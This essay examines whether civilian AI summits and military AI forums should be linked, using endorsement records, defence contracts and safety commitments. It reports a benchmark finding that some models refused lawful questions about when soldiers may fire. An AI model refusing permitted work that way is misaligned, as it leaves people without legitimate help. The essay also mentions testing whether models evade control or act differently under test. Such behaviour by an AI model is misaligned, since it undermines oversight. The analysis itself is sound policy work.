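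Fujimoto and Benz nevertheless propose investigating limits on computing power that would apply only to military AI, which they hope would leave civilian innovation free. But they also report that defence contractors are forming partnerships with AI companies to use frontier models, so an army could obey a limit on military training and still buy a model that a company had trained for civilian use.

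The World Internet Conference paper avoids some of these problems by staying general. It says international bodies should be able to suspend dangerous research and halt deployments, but does not explain how anyone would discover such research inside a defence ministry. Fujimoto and Benz consider this the central problem and accept that it may be impossible to solve for now. They would begin with confidence-building measures and meetings like the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists worked to reduce the role of nuclear weapons.

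### Red lines for both kinds of danger

A red line is a use or behaviour that governments agree never to allow. The World Internet Conference paper says the world still has no common red lines for AI. It calls for a consensus against AI escaping human control and for requirements for AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile applications. It also cites the Global Commission on military AI, which wants a legally binding agreement that humans will decide on any use of nuclear weapons. The UN secretary-general has asked nuclear-armed states to agree on the same principle.

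A list like this can cover both tracks without merging them, since governments can repeat the same wording in two forums. It may also appeal to governments that would reject a broad treaty, because each item is narrow and few leaders would defend the opposite.

The items differ much more in how easily outsiders can check them. A safety institute can test whether a commercial model helps a user make a pathogen, but no outsider can test whether a nuclear power has connected a model to its launch system. If governments put both promises in one list, the public might assume that someone is checking both. A sensible list would identify which promises outsiders can test and which they must take on trust.

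### Would links spread the military deadlock?

Governments that value the AI summits have reason to worry about closer contact with REAIM. Support for its texts fell from about sixty countries in 2023 and 2024 to 35 in 2026. RSIS (2026), a commentary from Singapore, notes that the latest text was the first that neither the United States nor China supported. Both had endorsed the 2023 text from The Hague, but of the two, only the United States endorsed the one from Seoul. A summit declaration might lose signatures in the same way if it had to include a military paragraph.

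Linking the two tracks is risky if it forces governments to settle military questions before they can agree on civilian ones, as a UN body or a joint declaration would. Sharing test methods avoids this problem because nobody has to vote on a test result. A host can also put military questions in a separate text, as France did in Paris.

Horowitz and Kahn advise middle powers to continue REAIM without worrying about how much the United States and China take part. That is good advice for training officers or comparing legal reviews. It would work less well for frontier models, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

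Campaigners have the opposite worry, that more forums give governments an excuse to avoid a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants binding rules on autonomous weapons, urged states not to let other initiatives distract them while the CCW talks stalled. It also objected that REAIM gave prominence to companies with an interest in selling military AI. The same companies might dominate a military session at an AI summit. A host could reduce the risk by sending the session's findings to the Geneva negotiators and leaving political declarations to them.

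### Do the summits still have enough to offer?

The case for linking military forums to the AI summits is weaker if the summits no longer do much about safety, as many participants thought by the time of the Paris summit. Even before Paris, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, urged the AI safety institutes to "reclaim safety as the focus of international conversations on AI" in *A Recommendation for the First Meeting of AI Safety Institutes*. The group evidently had more hope for the institutes than for the leaders' meetings.

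Military officials who want to learn how models fail should probably go to the institutes too, or to the scientists who write the international safety report. Both can keep doing useful work in a year when the summit host prefers to talk about investment.

The summits can still bring company executives and heads of government together. Velasco and colleagues credit the summits with strengthening safety teams inside AI companies and with getting companies to make the commitments at Seoul. At Geneva in 2027, the Swiss hosts could ask those companies whether their safety frameworks also apply to the versions of their AI they sell to armed forces. The companies could answer without any government having to sign a text on military AI.

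## Does leaving out military use keep rival powers at the table?

In February 2023, China and the United States both endorsed a call to action on military AI at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, so China was clearly willing to support some kind of statement on the subject. That August, Darren Jones predicted that military AI would be off the agenda if China came to Bletchley. He may still have been right, because a government can accept a general call to action and object to a debate about its own weapons.

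Keeping a rival "at the table" can mean getting its delegates to attend or getting its government to endorse the final text, and a host can get one without the other. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel all take part in the Geneva talks, which cover only autonomous weapons. They have a reason to attend that no summit offers, because a government that stays away gives up its veto.

### Who endorsed which text

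The table shows the five governments' choices on the main text from each summit and on the Political Declaration. For the AI summit in Seoul, it uses the ministers' statement, which more governments joined than the leaders' declaration. The totals for the REAIM summits come partly from RSIS. The first total for the Political Declaration comes from *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a commentary by two American defence officials, one of whom helped to develop the declaration. A dash means a government's choice is unclear.

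| Text | Endorsements | United States | China | Russia | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Endorsed | Endorsed | Absent | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Not invited | Endorsed (co-host) | — |
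| New Delhi, February 2026 | — | — | — | — | Host | — |
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed | — | — | — |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 of 96 attending | Endorsed | Did not endorse | — | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35, later 40, of 85 attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | — | — | — |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 32 by 1 November 2023, then more | Endorsed (drafter) | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | — | — |

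Accounts differ on several of these totals, mostly because governments can add their names after a summit closes. Capacity counted 35 endorsements at A Coruña, and RSIS counted 40 about three weeks later. Both figures are probably right for their dates, and either way fewer than half of the 85 governments attending endorsed the text. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 of 96 did, or 63 percent. That leaves about 36 that did not, whereas reports give roughly 30 refusals, but the counts of endorsements and refusals are both rounded. For The Hague, RSIS gives more than 50 endorsements and other accounts give about 60.

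Sources disagree on how many countries initially endorsed the Political Declaration. Vice President Harris spoke of 30 in her London speech, some accounts give 31, and Steene and Jenks report that she announced 32. Her figure looks rounded. The difference between 31 and 32 probably comes from whether the United States is counted as an endorser of its own text. More governments joined in the following days.

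None of these discrepancies affects the record of the United States or China.

### What Matt Clifford told Parliament

Six days after the Bletchley summit, the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had been the prime minister's representative for the summit. The transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), contains an unusually frank account of how the organisers handled China.

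Clifford said that all 28 countries attending had signed the Bletchley Declaration, "including, for the first time, the US and China". That is true of frontier AI, but both countries had endorsed the text on military AI in The Hague nine months earlier. He said the organisers "obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level" because of well-known differences with China. They accepted this because China was, by most measures, the second-biggest power in AI. He admitted that in the summer they would probably have been content just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

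The organisers gave up detail to get signatures. This supports the diplomatic argument for leaving out military AI, which was one of the subjects most likely to cause a quarrel. But if governments accepted a vague text on misuse and loss of control, they might also have accepted a vague sentence on military AI, as they had in The Hague.

The organisers handled the testing of AI models differently, by discussing it in a meeting that did not include China. Clifford described the first day as "broad and inclusive", with China taking part in full. On the second day the organisers ran two meetings. The technology secretary chaired one for ministers from all 28 countries, who agreed to the international scientific report. Sunak chaired the other, on security cooperation, which was only for "like-minded" governments: the G7, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. There, nine leading developers agreed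 to let governments, including their national security agencies, test new models for the most extreme risks before release.

The MP Aaron Bell asked whether China had refused to sign up to the testing. Clifford said there had been no disagreement, because the organisers had always intended the session for like-minded states. He called this "more a jurisdictional issue". Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China, he said, and Western ones did not serve customers inside it, so each side would have to test its own.

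That explanation is incomplete, because he gave other reasons too. He said the session was for countries with shared values and long-standing security cooperation, and that the organisers had judged early on that such a conversation with China would never be appropriate. The testing was intrusive, and officials would have had to reveal some of what they knew about cyber and biological threats, so trust would have been a problem even if both countries had used the same chatbots.

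The point about separate markets has since weakened, as Bell suspected it might. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, Western governments have a direct interest in how China tests its models, and a session without China can give them little influence over that testing.

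Bletchley's agenda was civilian, yet the organisers still had to divide it once it touched security. A supporter of the two-track split could reasonably conclude that military AI would have been harder still. But China accepted its exclusion from one session and still signed the declaration, so the organisers could deal with a sensitive subject without dropping it from the summit. They might have handled military AI the same way, in a session for like-minded countries.

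That suggestion has two problems. Chinese officials might have tolerated a closed meeting about OpenAI's products but objected to one about their own armed forces. And a session on military AI among like-minded countries would have been open to Drone Wars UK's complaint that Britain mainly discusses the subject with its allies.

Clifford would not describe the negotiations, but when the committee's chair asked where agreement had been hardest, he named topics including open-source models and how broadly to define safety. Those disputes were about the text the governments had in front of them, so they cannot show how China would have responded if the British had proposed a paragraph on military AI.

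### How much the topic explains

The United States has not endorsed civilian texts more readily than military ones, as we would expect if leaving out military AI kept rivals on board. It endorsed all five texts in the table that date from before President Trump's return to office in January 2025, three of them military and two civilian. Since then it has declined both the civilian statement in Paris and the military text in A Coruña.

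The change of government explains those refusals better than the topic does. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That objection applies to civilian AI as much as to military AI. RSIS points out that in the weeks around the A Coruña summit, Washington was also quarrelling with European governments over Greenland, the war in Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies.

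Britain declined to sign the civilian text in Paris but signed the military one in A Coruña a year later, the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were right.

China's record fits the argument slightly better. It endorsed two of the three civilian texts on which its choice is clear (Bletchley and Paris) and one of the four military ones (The Hague). But seven texts are very few from which to infer a preference for civilian subjects. If China's three endorsements had been distributed among them at random, at least two would have gone to civilian texts in 13 of the 35 possible combinations, or about 37 percent of the time.

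The Political Declaration is also a doubtful case to include. Steene and Jenks stress that it preserves each state's ability to develop military AI, so China would have given up little by endorsing it. But the United States had drafted it and was collecting the endorsements, which is reason enough for Beijing to stay away, whatever its subject. If the Declaration is excluded, China endorsed two of three civilian texts and one of three military texts, and a single different decision would make the counts equal.

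South Korea provides a cleaner comparison, because it hosted both kinds of summit in the same city four months apart. The United States endorsed both texts and China endorsed neither. China's refusal in May counts against the diplomatic argument, because leaving out military use was evidently not enough to win its support. The ministers' statement was about civilian technology, and Clifford had told MPs he expected China to take part in Seoul, but China is not among the 27 countries on the statement.

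India and Israel, by contrast, joined the statement in May but did not endorse the military text in September. The topic does seem to have mattered to these two governments, although Israel was fighting in Gaza at the time and the military text dealt with human oversight in much more detail than the May statement did. Jones and Frank were thinking of China when they warned about rivalry at a summit, but the evidence from Seoul suggests they would have had a stronger case with India, which had no comparable quarrel with the hosts or with Washington.

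Russia's record is weak evidence about the topic's effect because its absence was sometimes the host's choice, as in Paris. A 2025 vote in the UN General Assembly does cover all five governments. The assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either voted against it or abstained. Two of those states had accepted a central part of the same idea a year earlier.

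### What American and Chinese leaders have agreed

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes this as the first such agreement between the two powers. The agreement took "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

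Xi was still in power when China declined to support the UN resolution in 2025, so a change of leader cannot explain China's shift, though it might explain that of the United States. But the forum and the wording had changed. In Lima, China accepted one sentence about one decision, and the only other party was a power with a larger arsenal. At the UN, it faced a broader text that other governments had written. Chinese officials seem to care at least as much about who else is taking part, and exactly what China is promising, as about whether the subject is military.

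The United States and China began to talk about AI more regularly in 2026. In May CNAS urged Trump to raise military AI with Xi, arguing that the two countries could agree on ways to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on new technology. When the leaders met at the White House on 24 September, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). Two days later, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they had nevertheless agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November.

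They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The next day Bessent said on CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip and said that competition over the technology would not affect it. That week the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, so the leaders had apparently reached a military understanding during a civilian dispute.

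AsiaOne quotes Bessent describing the agreement in three ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. The last version is the narrowest and leaves much the same gap as the French declaration on weapons, since a general who orders an offensive could still send out drones that choose their own targets. The first is the broadest and would also require a person to be involved each time a drone decided to fire, but "involved" could mean approving a list of targets in a few seconds.

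The official Chinese account is narrower. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He does not mention armed forces. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, whereas it says the two sides *agreed* to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship.

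The omission does not prove Bessent wrong, because governments choose what to include in these accounts, and Xinhua also left out the new chip restrictions. There is still reason to be cautious about American descriptions of what Xi has accepted. In September the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but Xinhua's English account of the Shenzhen meeting uses "artificial intelligence".

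Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. For now, the understanding is best treated as an American report of a spoken agreement. The Lima statement, which was narrower and took a year to negotiate, is stronger evidence that the two powers can agree on a military use of AI.

Both meetings give some support to the case for separate tracks. The leaders discussed military AI without dozens of other delegations or company executives listening, and neither conversation took place at an AI summit. Trump rejected global AI rules at the same gathering where he reportedly accepted a military promise to Xi. This suggests that rivals may prefer to settle such questions one on one, but not that they would leave a larger meeting because someone mentioned military AI.

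### How to separate the topic from the host, the wording and the date

The record of signatures is limited as evidence of cause because hosts negotiate texts in advance and remove what they think important guests will reject, as the British did when they kept the Bletchley Declaration general. A military text that China endorsed may have been unusually weak, and a civilian text may have attracted signatures because it was vague, so the number of signatures partly reflects how carefully the host drafted the text.

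The host, wording and date changed along with the topic. The only two texts in the table that both the United States and China are known to have endorsed, one civilian and one military, date from 2023, before the change of government in Washington. Britain had worked hard to bring China to Bletchley, while the United States drafted the Political Declaration. Even the two summits in Seoul had different wording, and one took place before the summer and the other after it.

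France came closest to a controlled test in February 2025, when it offered governments two texts in the same week. About 60 signed the main statement, and 26 to 28 supported the declaration on AI in weapons. Because the host and date were the same, this gap is better evidence that military subjects reduce the number of signatures than a comparison between Bletchley and The Hague. But the weapons declaration also contained a more specific promise, and it is unclear whether French diplomats promoted it as widely. The weapons declaration did not stop China from signing the main statement.

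Switzerland could run a better test at the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. It could circulate a declaration with a paragraph on military AI, written in the same general language as the rest, and let each government sign with or without that paragraph. It would have to announce the paragraph before delegations accepted their invitations. If China then stayed away, Jones's prediction would look right. If China came and signed everything except the paragraph, the topic would have kept it from endorsing that paragraph but not from attending. If China came but refused the whole declaration, as it did the Seoul statement in 2024, the reason would probably be something other than military AI.

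One summit would still be only one case, and a dispute over Taiwan that month could affect the outcome. Evidence about motives would help more than another list of signatories. The British government's correspondence with Beijing before Bletchley might show whether Chinese officials asked to keep military AI off the programme, the British offered to leave it off, or nobody raised it. An earlier clue could come in mid-December 2026, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. If China confirms in writing there what Bessent reported from Shenzhen, it will be harder to argue that its officials cannot discuss the subject in front of others.

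## Can one model be governed under two sets of rules?

Separate rules for civilian and military AI are easy to maintain when the systems are different, such as a chatbot and a guided missile. They are harder to maintain when an army and the public use the same model, because both are exposed to any fault that civilian testers miss.

### How far armed forces use public models

In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, an internal website meant to give more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. The first was a government version of Google's Gemini. By July 2026 the site had almost 1.7 million users, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). On 31 August the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, as Vincent reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in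 Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

Much of this is office work. The Pentagon cleared ChatGPT Mil, its version of ChatGPT, for sensitive but unclassified documents, and expects staff to use it for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staff can also set it up to do repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms. An official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working on text, and wanted staff to be able to choose between them.

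Other uses are closer to combat and espionage. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company will not provide models without safety training or with their "guardrails off", so these models are presumably closely related to the public ones. The National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, has been testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos for cyber defence and digital espionage, along with the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours during one government test.

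An army can also adapt a model that its developer has published for anyone to download. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list two based on Meta's Llama: Defense Llama, which the American company Scale AI offers for command and targeting, and the Chinese army's ChatBIT. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that developers cannot recall such a model once released, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

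It is not clear how closely the military versions match the public ones. The Pentagon's announcement describes what staff see on the screen, not the model underneath, so OpenAI may have changed the model more than the announcement suggests. The evidence is also mostly American, but British forces may not be very different, since Cole and Wilkinson report that Britain's plans for military AI rely on American technology.

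### No exemption for military customers

Google, OpenAI and xAI all joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. The text, which the UK Government announced with South Korea, has no exemption for government or military customers and does not mention armed forces.

Several of the promises fit military sales fairly well. Companies said they would consider the context in which they deploy a model and its foreseeable use and misuse. Their thresholds for intolerable risk should align with the relevant international agreements their home governments have joined, which could include treaties on the conduct of war. If a company cannot bring a risk below its threshold, it has promised not to deploy the model, even to its own government.

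The companies promised more than the governments did. Ministers at Seoul wrote about frameworks for "commercially or publicly available" models, but the companies' text has no such limit and would cover a model they built in secret for a defence ministry.

However, each company decides which risks get a threshold. A developer could set thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, then sell its model to an army for choosing targets without breaking its commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework of G42, an Emirati company that signed at Seoul. At the highest level, G42's safeguards should withstand attempts at misuse "with support from state programs". G42 sensibly prepared for governments that attack its model, but those safeguards do little when a government has a contract to use it.

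Home governments also have two roles. Under the commitments, they can test a model, advise on its thresholds and receive details too sensitive to publish. If the home government is also the customer, the company reports to an institution that wants the product. Different departments may do the testing and the buying, but they answer to the same president or prime minister.

The promises are voluntary. In July 2025 an MP asked what the British government was doing to make companies honour them. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected companies to keep their agreements, and that the AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers. Her answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), mentions no penalty.

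### One model from training to a defence contract

Suppose an American company that joined the Seoul commitments trains a general-purpose model. It sells the model to the public in the United States and Europe, and later supplies it to the Pentagon on the terms OpenAI has published. The table shows the main rules at each step.

| Step | Seoul commitments | Company's own rules | Law | Military rules |
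|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Assess risks as appropriate; protect the model from theft | Safety framework | EU AI Act, because the company will sell in Europe | None |
| Testing before release | Assess risks, and consider outside tests as appropriate | Tests for the severe risks it has chosen | EU AI Act | None |
| Decision to release | Do not deploy if risks stay above the thresholds | Its thresholds | EU AI Act | None |
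| Public release | Report the model's limitations and inappropriate uses | Terms of use | EU AI Act and data protection law | None |
| Defence contract | The same promises, with no exemption | Contract terms and technical safeguards | Laws of war and American law | Pentagon directive on autonomous systems |

A company training a model may not know that an army will buy it. The company assesses the model's risks and guards its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. No military rule applies yet, and few would apply even if the company were building the model for an army. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that governments have no binding standards for designing, validating or deploying military AI.

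Before release, the company tests whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack, and whether it might evade human control. It may also let a safety institute run its own tests. An army would want the results, but they would not show whether the model understands the laws of war. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, found that existing safety benchmarks do not cover this, so they wrote their own test.

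The test has 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military documents on the laws of war, the use of force and professional ethics. In one question, a unit finds a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the unit may attack only if it takes feasible precautions and the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Among the models whose averages Johns and colleagues list, scores ranged from 81% to about 95%.

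These scores are only a rough guide. Many of the models were small or old, and picking the right option is much easier than giving good advice during a battle. Claude, GPT and Gemini models also drafted the questions, which may have helped models from the same families, although people checked the answers against the documents.

Johns and colleagues also found that civilian safeguards can interfere with military work. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused some questions about when soldiers may fire, apparently because words such as "engage" set off their filters against violence. Refusals were rare, but they would have left soldiers without help in obeying the law.

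A test for dangerous capabilities can also show a military buyer what a model is useful for. When Mythos found weaknesses in classified systems, the result could have given a safety institute a reason to want stricter safeguards and an intelligence agency a reason to use the model.

The company then compares its results with its thresholds. For biological weapons, developers have worried particularly about models that help novices, so a reassuring result is weak evidence of how much the model would help an army with its own experts. Once the company is satisfied, it releases the model with terms of use and a description of its limitations.

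Once the company releases the chatbot, the EU AI Act binds the company even if a European defence ministry subscribes, but the Act does not cover the ministry's military use.

The biggest change is in OpenAI's defence contract, which lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI lists three red lines: mass surveillance inside the United States, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

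The contract's wording on weapons is narrower than the red line. It bars the Pentagon from using the models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control.

OpenAI relies on technical safeguards to make up the difference. It runs the models on cloud servers, not on drones or other equipment in the field. It also controls the software that looks for forbidden uses, and has staff with security clearance working alongside the Pentagon. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That is plausible for a drone that has lost radio contact, but a model on a server could still draw up the list of targets that the drone later attacks. The published terms require a human to approve that list only if existing law or policy requires it.

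The contract also cites Pentagon directive 3000.09, which requires the military to test AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems under realistic conditions before deploying it. This is the only specifically military test in the example. It would not apply to an analyst who uses the model to summarise intercepted calls, even if her summary later helps an officer choose a target. The laws of war, the contract and any internal Pentagon rules still apply to her work. The REAIM texts and the Political Declaration recommend further precautions to governments but are not legally binding.

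OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so the Pentagon could not widen its rights by relaxing them later. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the directive (25 January 2023) but not for the law, regulation and policy mentioned in the clause on human control. OpenAI has published only the language it considers relevant, so an unpublished clause may settle the point.

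OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke its terms, but the family of someone killed in a strike could not enforce those terms. Because the systems are classified, the family would probably never learn about the breach.

The terms also depend on what each company can negotiate. OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger wording on domestic surveillance within days of their agreement, and OpenAI said that agencies such as the NSA would need a new contract. Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and any use connected with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from military contracts, and a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September 2026, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

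An army may also change a model after acquiring it, for example by compressing it to run on a smaller computer, such as one in a vehicle. *WARBENCH* (2026), which tests military decision-making in 136 scenarios, reports "catastrophic failures" in models that the researchers had compressed heavily. Tests of the full-size version may therefore show little about how the copy that soldiers use will behave. OpenAI's cloud-only rule should prevent this problem for its own models. A developer that publishes its model for download may never see the compressed copy, although it promised at Seoul to assess risks throughout the model's life.

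### What the testers and scientists cover

The safety institutes already have some contact with defence bodies. When Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the risks of frontier AI. In November 2024 the American institute set up a task force that included the Defense Department to test models for national security risks. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and asked it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

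This work is mostly about what hostile people might do with a model, not whether the model is fit for a country's own army, but the two questions overlap. Stanciuc reports that Britain was at first one of the few countries that could evaluate Mythos, and the results would presumably interest its defence ministry as much as its technology ministry.

The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley has covered even less of the subject. The January 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), excludes military applications such as autonomous weapons and describes them as "covered in other fora". The British organisers gave a similar reason for leaving bias and mass automation out of the Bletchley summit. But independent scientists wrote the report more than a year after the summit, so it does not show why the organisers left out military AI.

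The 2026 edition is narrower still, covering only risks that emerge at the frontier of AI, and has no chapter on military use. Bengio and colleagues intended it to complement the work of other bodies, including the UN's new scientific panel, which published a preliminary report in July 2026. But the panel's mandate is non-military, so it cannot cover the military uses that the safety report leaves out.

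Officers could still learn a lot from the 2026 report. Bengio and colleagues found that developers can reduce a model's failures, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. They also describe automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. The hasty checks that Israeli soldiers reportedly made on Lavender's suggestions may have been an example.

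Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, also leave out military use, although they call it important. This omission is in tension with their main recommendation. They argue that because risks now spread across settings, organisations and borders, separate efforts to govern them must be closely connected.

An assessment of how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of frontier AI found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Because the assessment covered only non-military settings, a country could do well in its ratings even if that country's armed forces reported nothing.

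Secrecy also gives researchers a practical reason to leave out military AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) excludes defence because governments often regulate it through unpublished documents, and researchers cannot tell whether a rule is unpublished or does not exist. Citizens have the same difficulty, since a defence ministry may have excellent rules for its language models that nobody outside can confirm.

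### Separate rules for separate uses

Defenders of the split can reply that harm depends on how people use a model, and that separate rules for separate uses are normal. A lorry needs working brakes whether it carries bread or ammunition, and the army has further rules for the ammunition. This doesn't mean that one ministry should regulate both food and weapons. The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to products with both civilian and military uses.

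The refusals in ARMOR 2025 support this reply. A public chatbot can reasonably be cautious about questions on killing, but a military lawyer needs a direct answer about when an attack would be illegal. A single set of rules would either make the chatbot too permissive or keep the lawyer from getting that answer.

But a general-purpose model is easier to put to a new use than a lorry. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, argues that organisations used to learn about safety while building a tool for one task, because they had to define the task and measure how well the tool did it. With a general-purpose model they can skip this work, and a new use requires only a new prompt. A unit that uses a model for travel forms could prompt it the next day to rank suspects.

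Separate rules work only if somebody notices when a model's use changes. The Pentagon's security clearance for ChatGPT Mil would not be enough, because it concerns the data that staff may enter, not the quality of the answers. OpenAI's monitoring could catch some changes in its classified deployment, but it is less likely to catch a gradual one, such as officers coming to approve a planning assistant's suggestions without reading them.

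A fault in a model can also affect both its civilian and military uses. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to have the same weaknesses as any other AI. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* warns that if finance and health care depend on a few models, one bug could disrupt both at once. If an army relied on the same models, the bug could disrupt it and the country's hospitals at the same time.

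These problems are a reason to divide the work differently rather than write one set of rules for everything. Civilian testers could examine the model, including whether it stops when told to and whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Defence ministries could examine each military use and decide how many errors to accept. *WARBENCH* recommends that armies buy only models that score well on legal compliance and estimate their own uncertainty accurately. Its tests suggested that the frontier models of early 2026 were not ready to make tactical decisions unsupervised.

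The civilian rules already exist, though much of what they cover is voluntary. The military rules are much harder for outsiders to see, and for uses other than weapons they may consist largely of contracts. An AI summit could not fill that gap by itself, but its host could at least ask each company whether it sold the defence ministry the same version of its model that it tested.

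## Do the military agreements cover frontier models?

The two-track split leaves a gap because governments have only partly used the military forums to deal with armies' use of frontier AI. Their military texts apply to every kind of AI an army might adopt, but most of the measures suit a system built for one task better than a general-purpose model.

The Political Declaration of 2023 consists mainly of ten measures, which Steene and Jenks reprint with a commentary. The REAIM summits produced the *Call to Action* (2023) in The Hague, the *Blueprint for Action* (2024) in Seoul, and *Pathways to Action* in A Coruña. The Global Commission on military AI (GC REAIM) published its advice in *Responsible by Design* (2025).

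States used the General Assembly's two resolutions on military AI mainly to request a report and arrange talks, so most of the substance is in the views that governments sent the secretary-general, which Bruun and colleagues summarise.

The table compares the texts on seven questions. None of the texts is legally binding, so "yes" means only that the text makes a recommendation. A dash means that the summary of the UN views does not settle the question.

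| Question | Political Declaration (2023) | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Commission's report (2025) | Pathways to Action (2026) | UN report and resolutions (2024–2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names general-purpose or generative models? | No | No | No | Yes | No, but names artificial general intelligence | — |
| Asks for testing before deployment? | Yes, over the whole life of a system | Only warns of the danger of too little testing | Only promises more talks | Yes | Partly: "promote" testing, "consider" risk assessments | — |
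| Addresses loss of control? | Partly: ability to switch systems off | Partly: human oversight | Partly: safeguards and human involvement | Yes, mainly as human control over decisions | Names it as a risk | Yes, mainly over the use of force |
| Addresses theft of model weights? | No | No | Partly: keep capabilities from "irresponsible actors" | Partly: warns that models spread easily | Partly: confidentiality of data | — |
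| Addresses dependence on a commercial developer? | No | Only notes that civilian developers lead | No | Partly: conditions in contracts | No | — |
| Addresses human control of nuclear weapons? | No | No | Yes | Yes, and wants it to be binding | No | Yes, in the secretary-general's advice |
| Places a duty on companies? | No | No, only a call for support | No, only an invitation | No, only guidance | No, only an invitation | No, but states want to discuss national regulation |

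### General-purpose models and testing

The organisers of the A Coruña summit clearly had frontier AI in mind. According to REAIM's programme (2026), the first plenary was called "The Frontier Challenge: Artificial General Intelligence (AGI), Agentics, and Human Control". In REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, governments then warned about systems that developers still hoped to build, artificial general intelligence "or even Artificial Superintelligence". They did not mention generative or general-purpose models, although the Pentagon had given American soldiers access to such models through GenAI.mil two months earlier.

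The commissioners were more specific, describing how generative models invent plausible falsehoods and agree with users who are wrong. They also noted that models trained on very large datasets often have abilities that nobody planned.

The Political Declaration contains the firmest promise by governments on testing. Under it, states should ensure that military AI undergoes "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" throughout its life. If a system keeps learning or updating, they should also check that its critical safety features still work. The promise to make these checks suits commercial models fairly well, because developers update them often.

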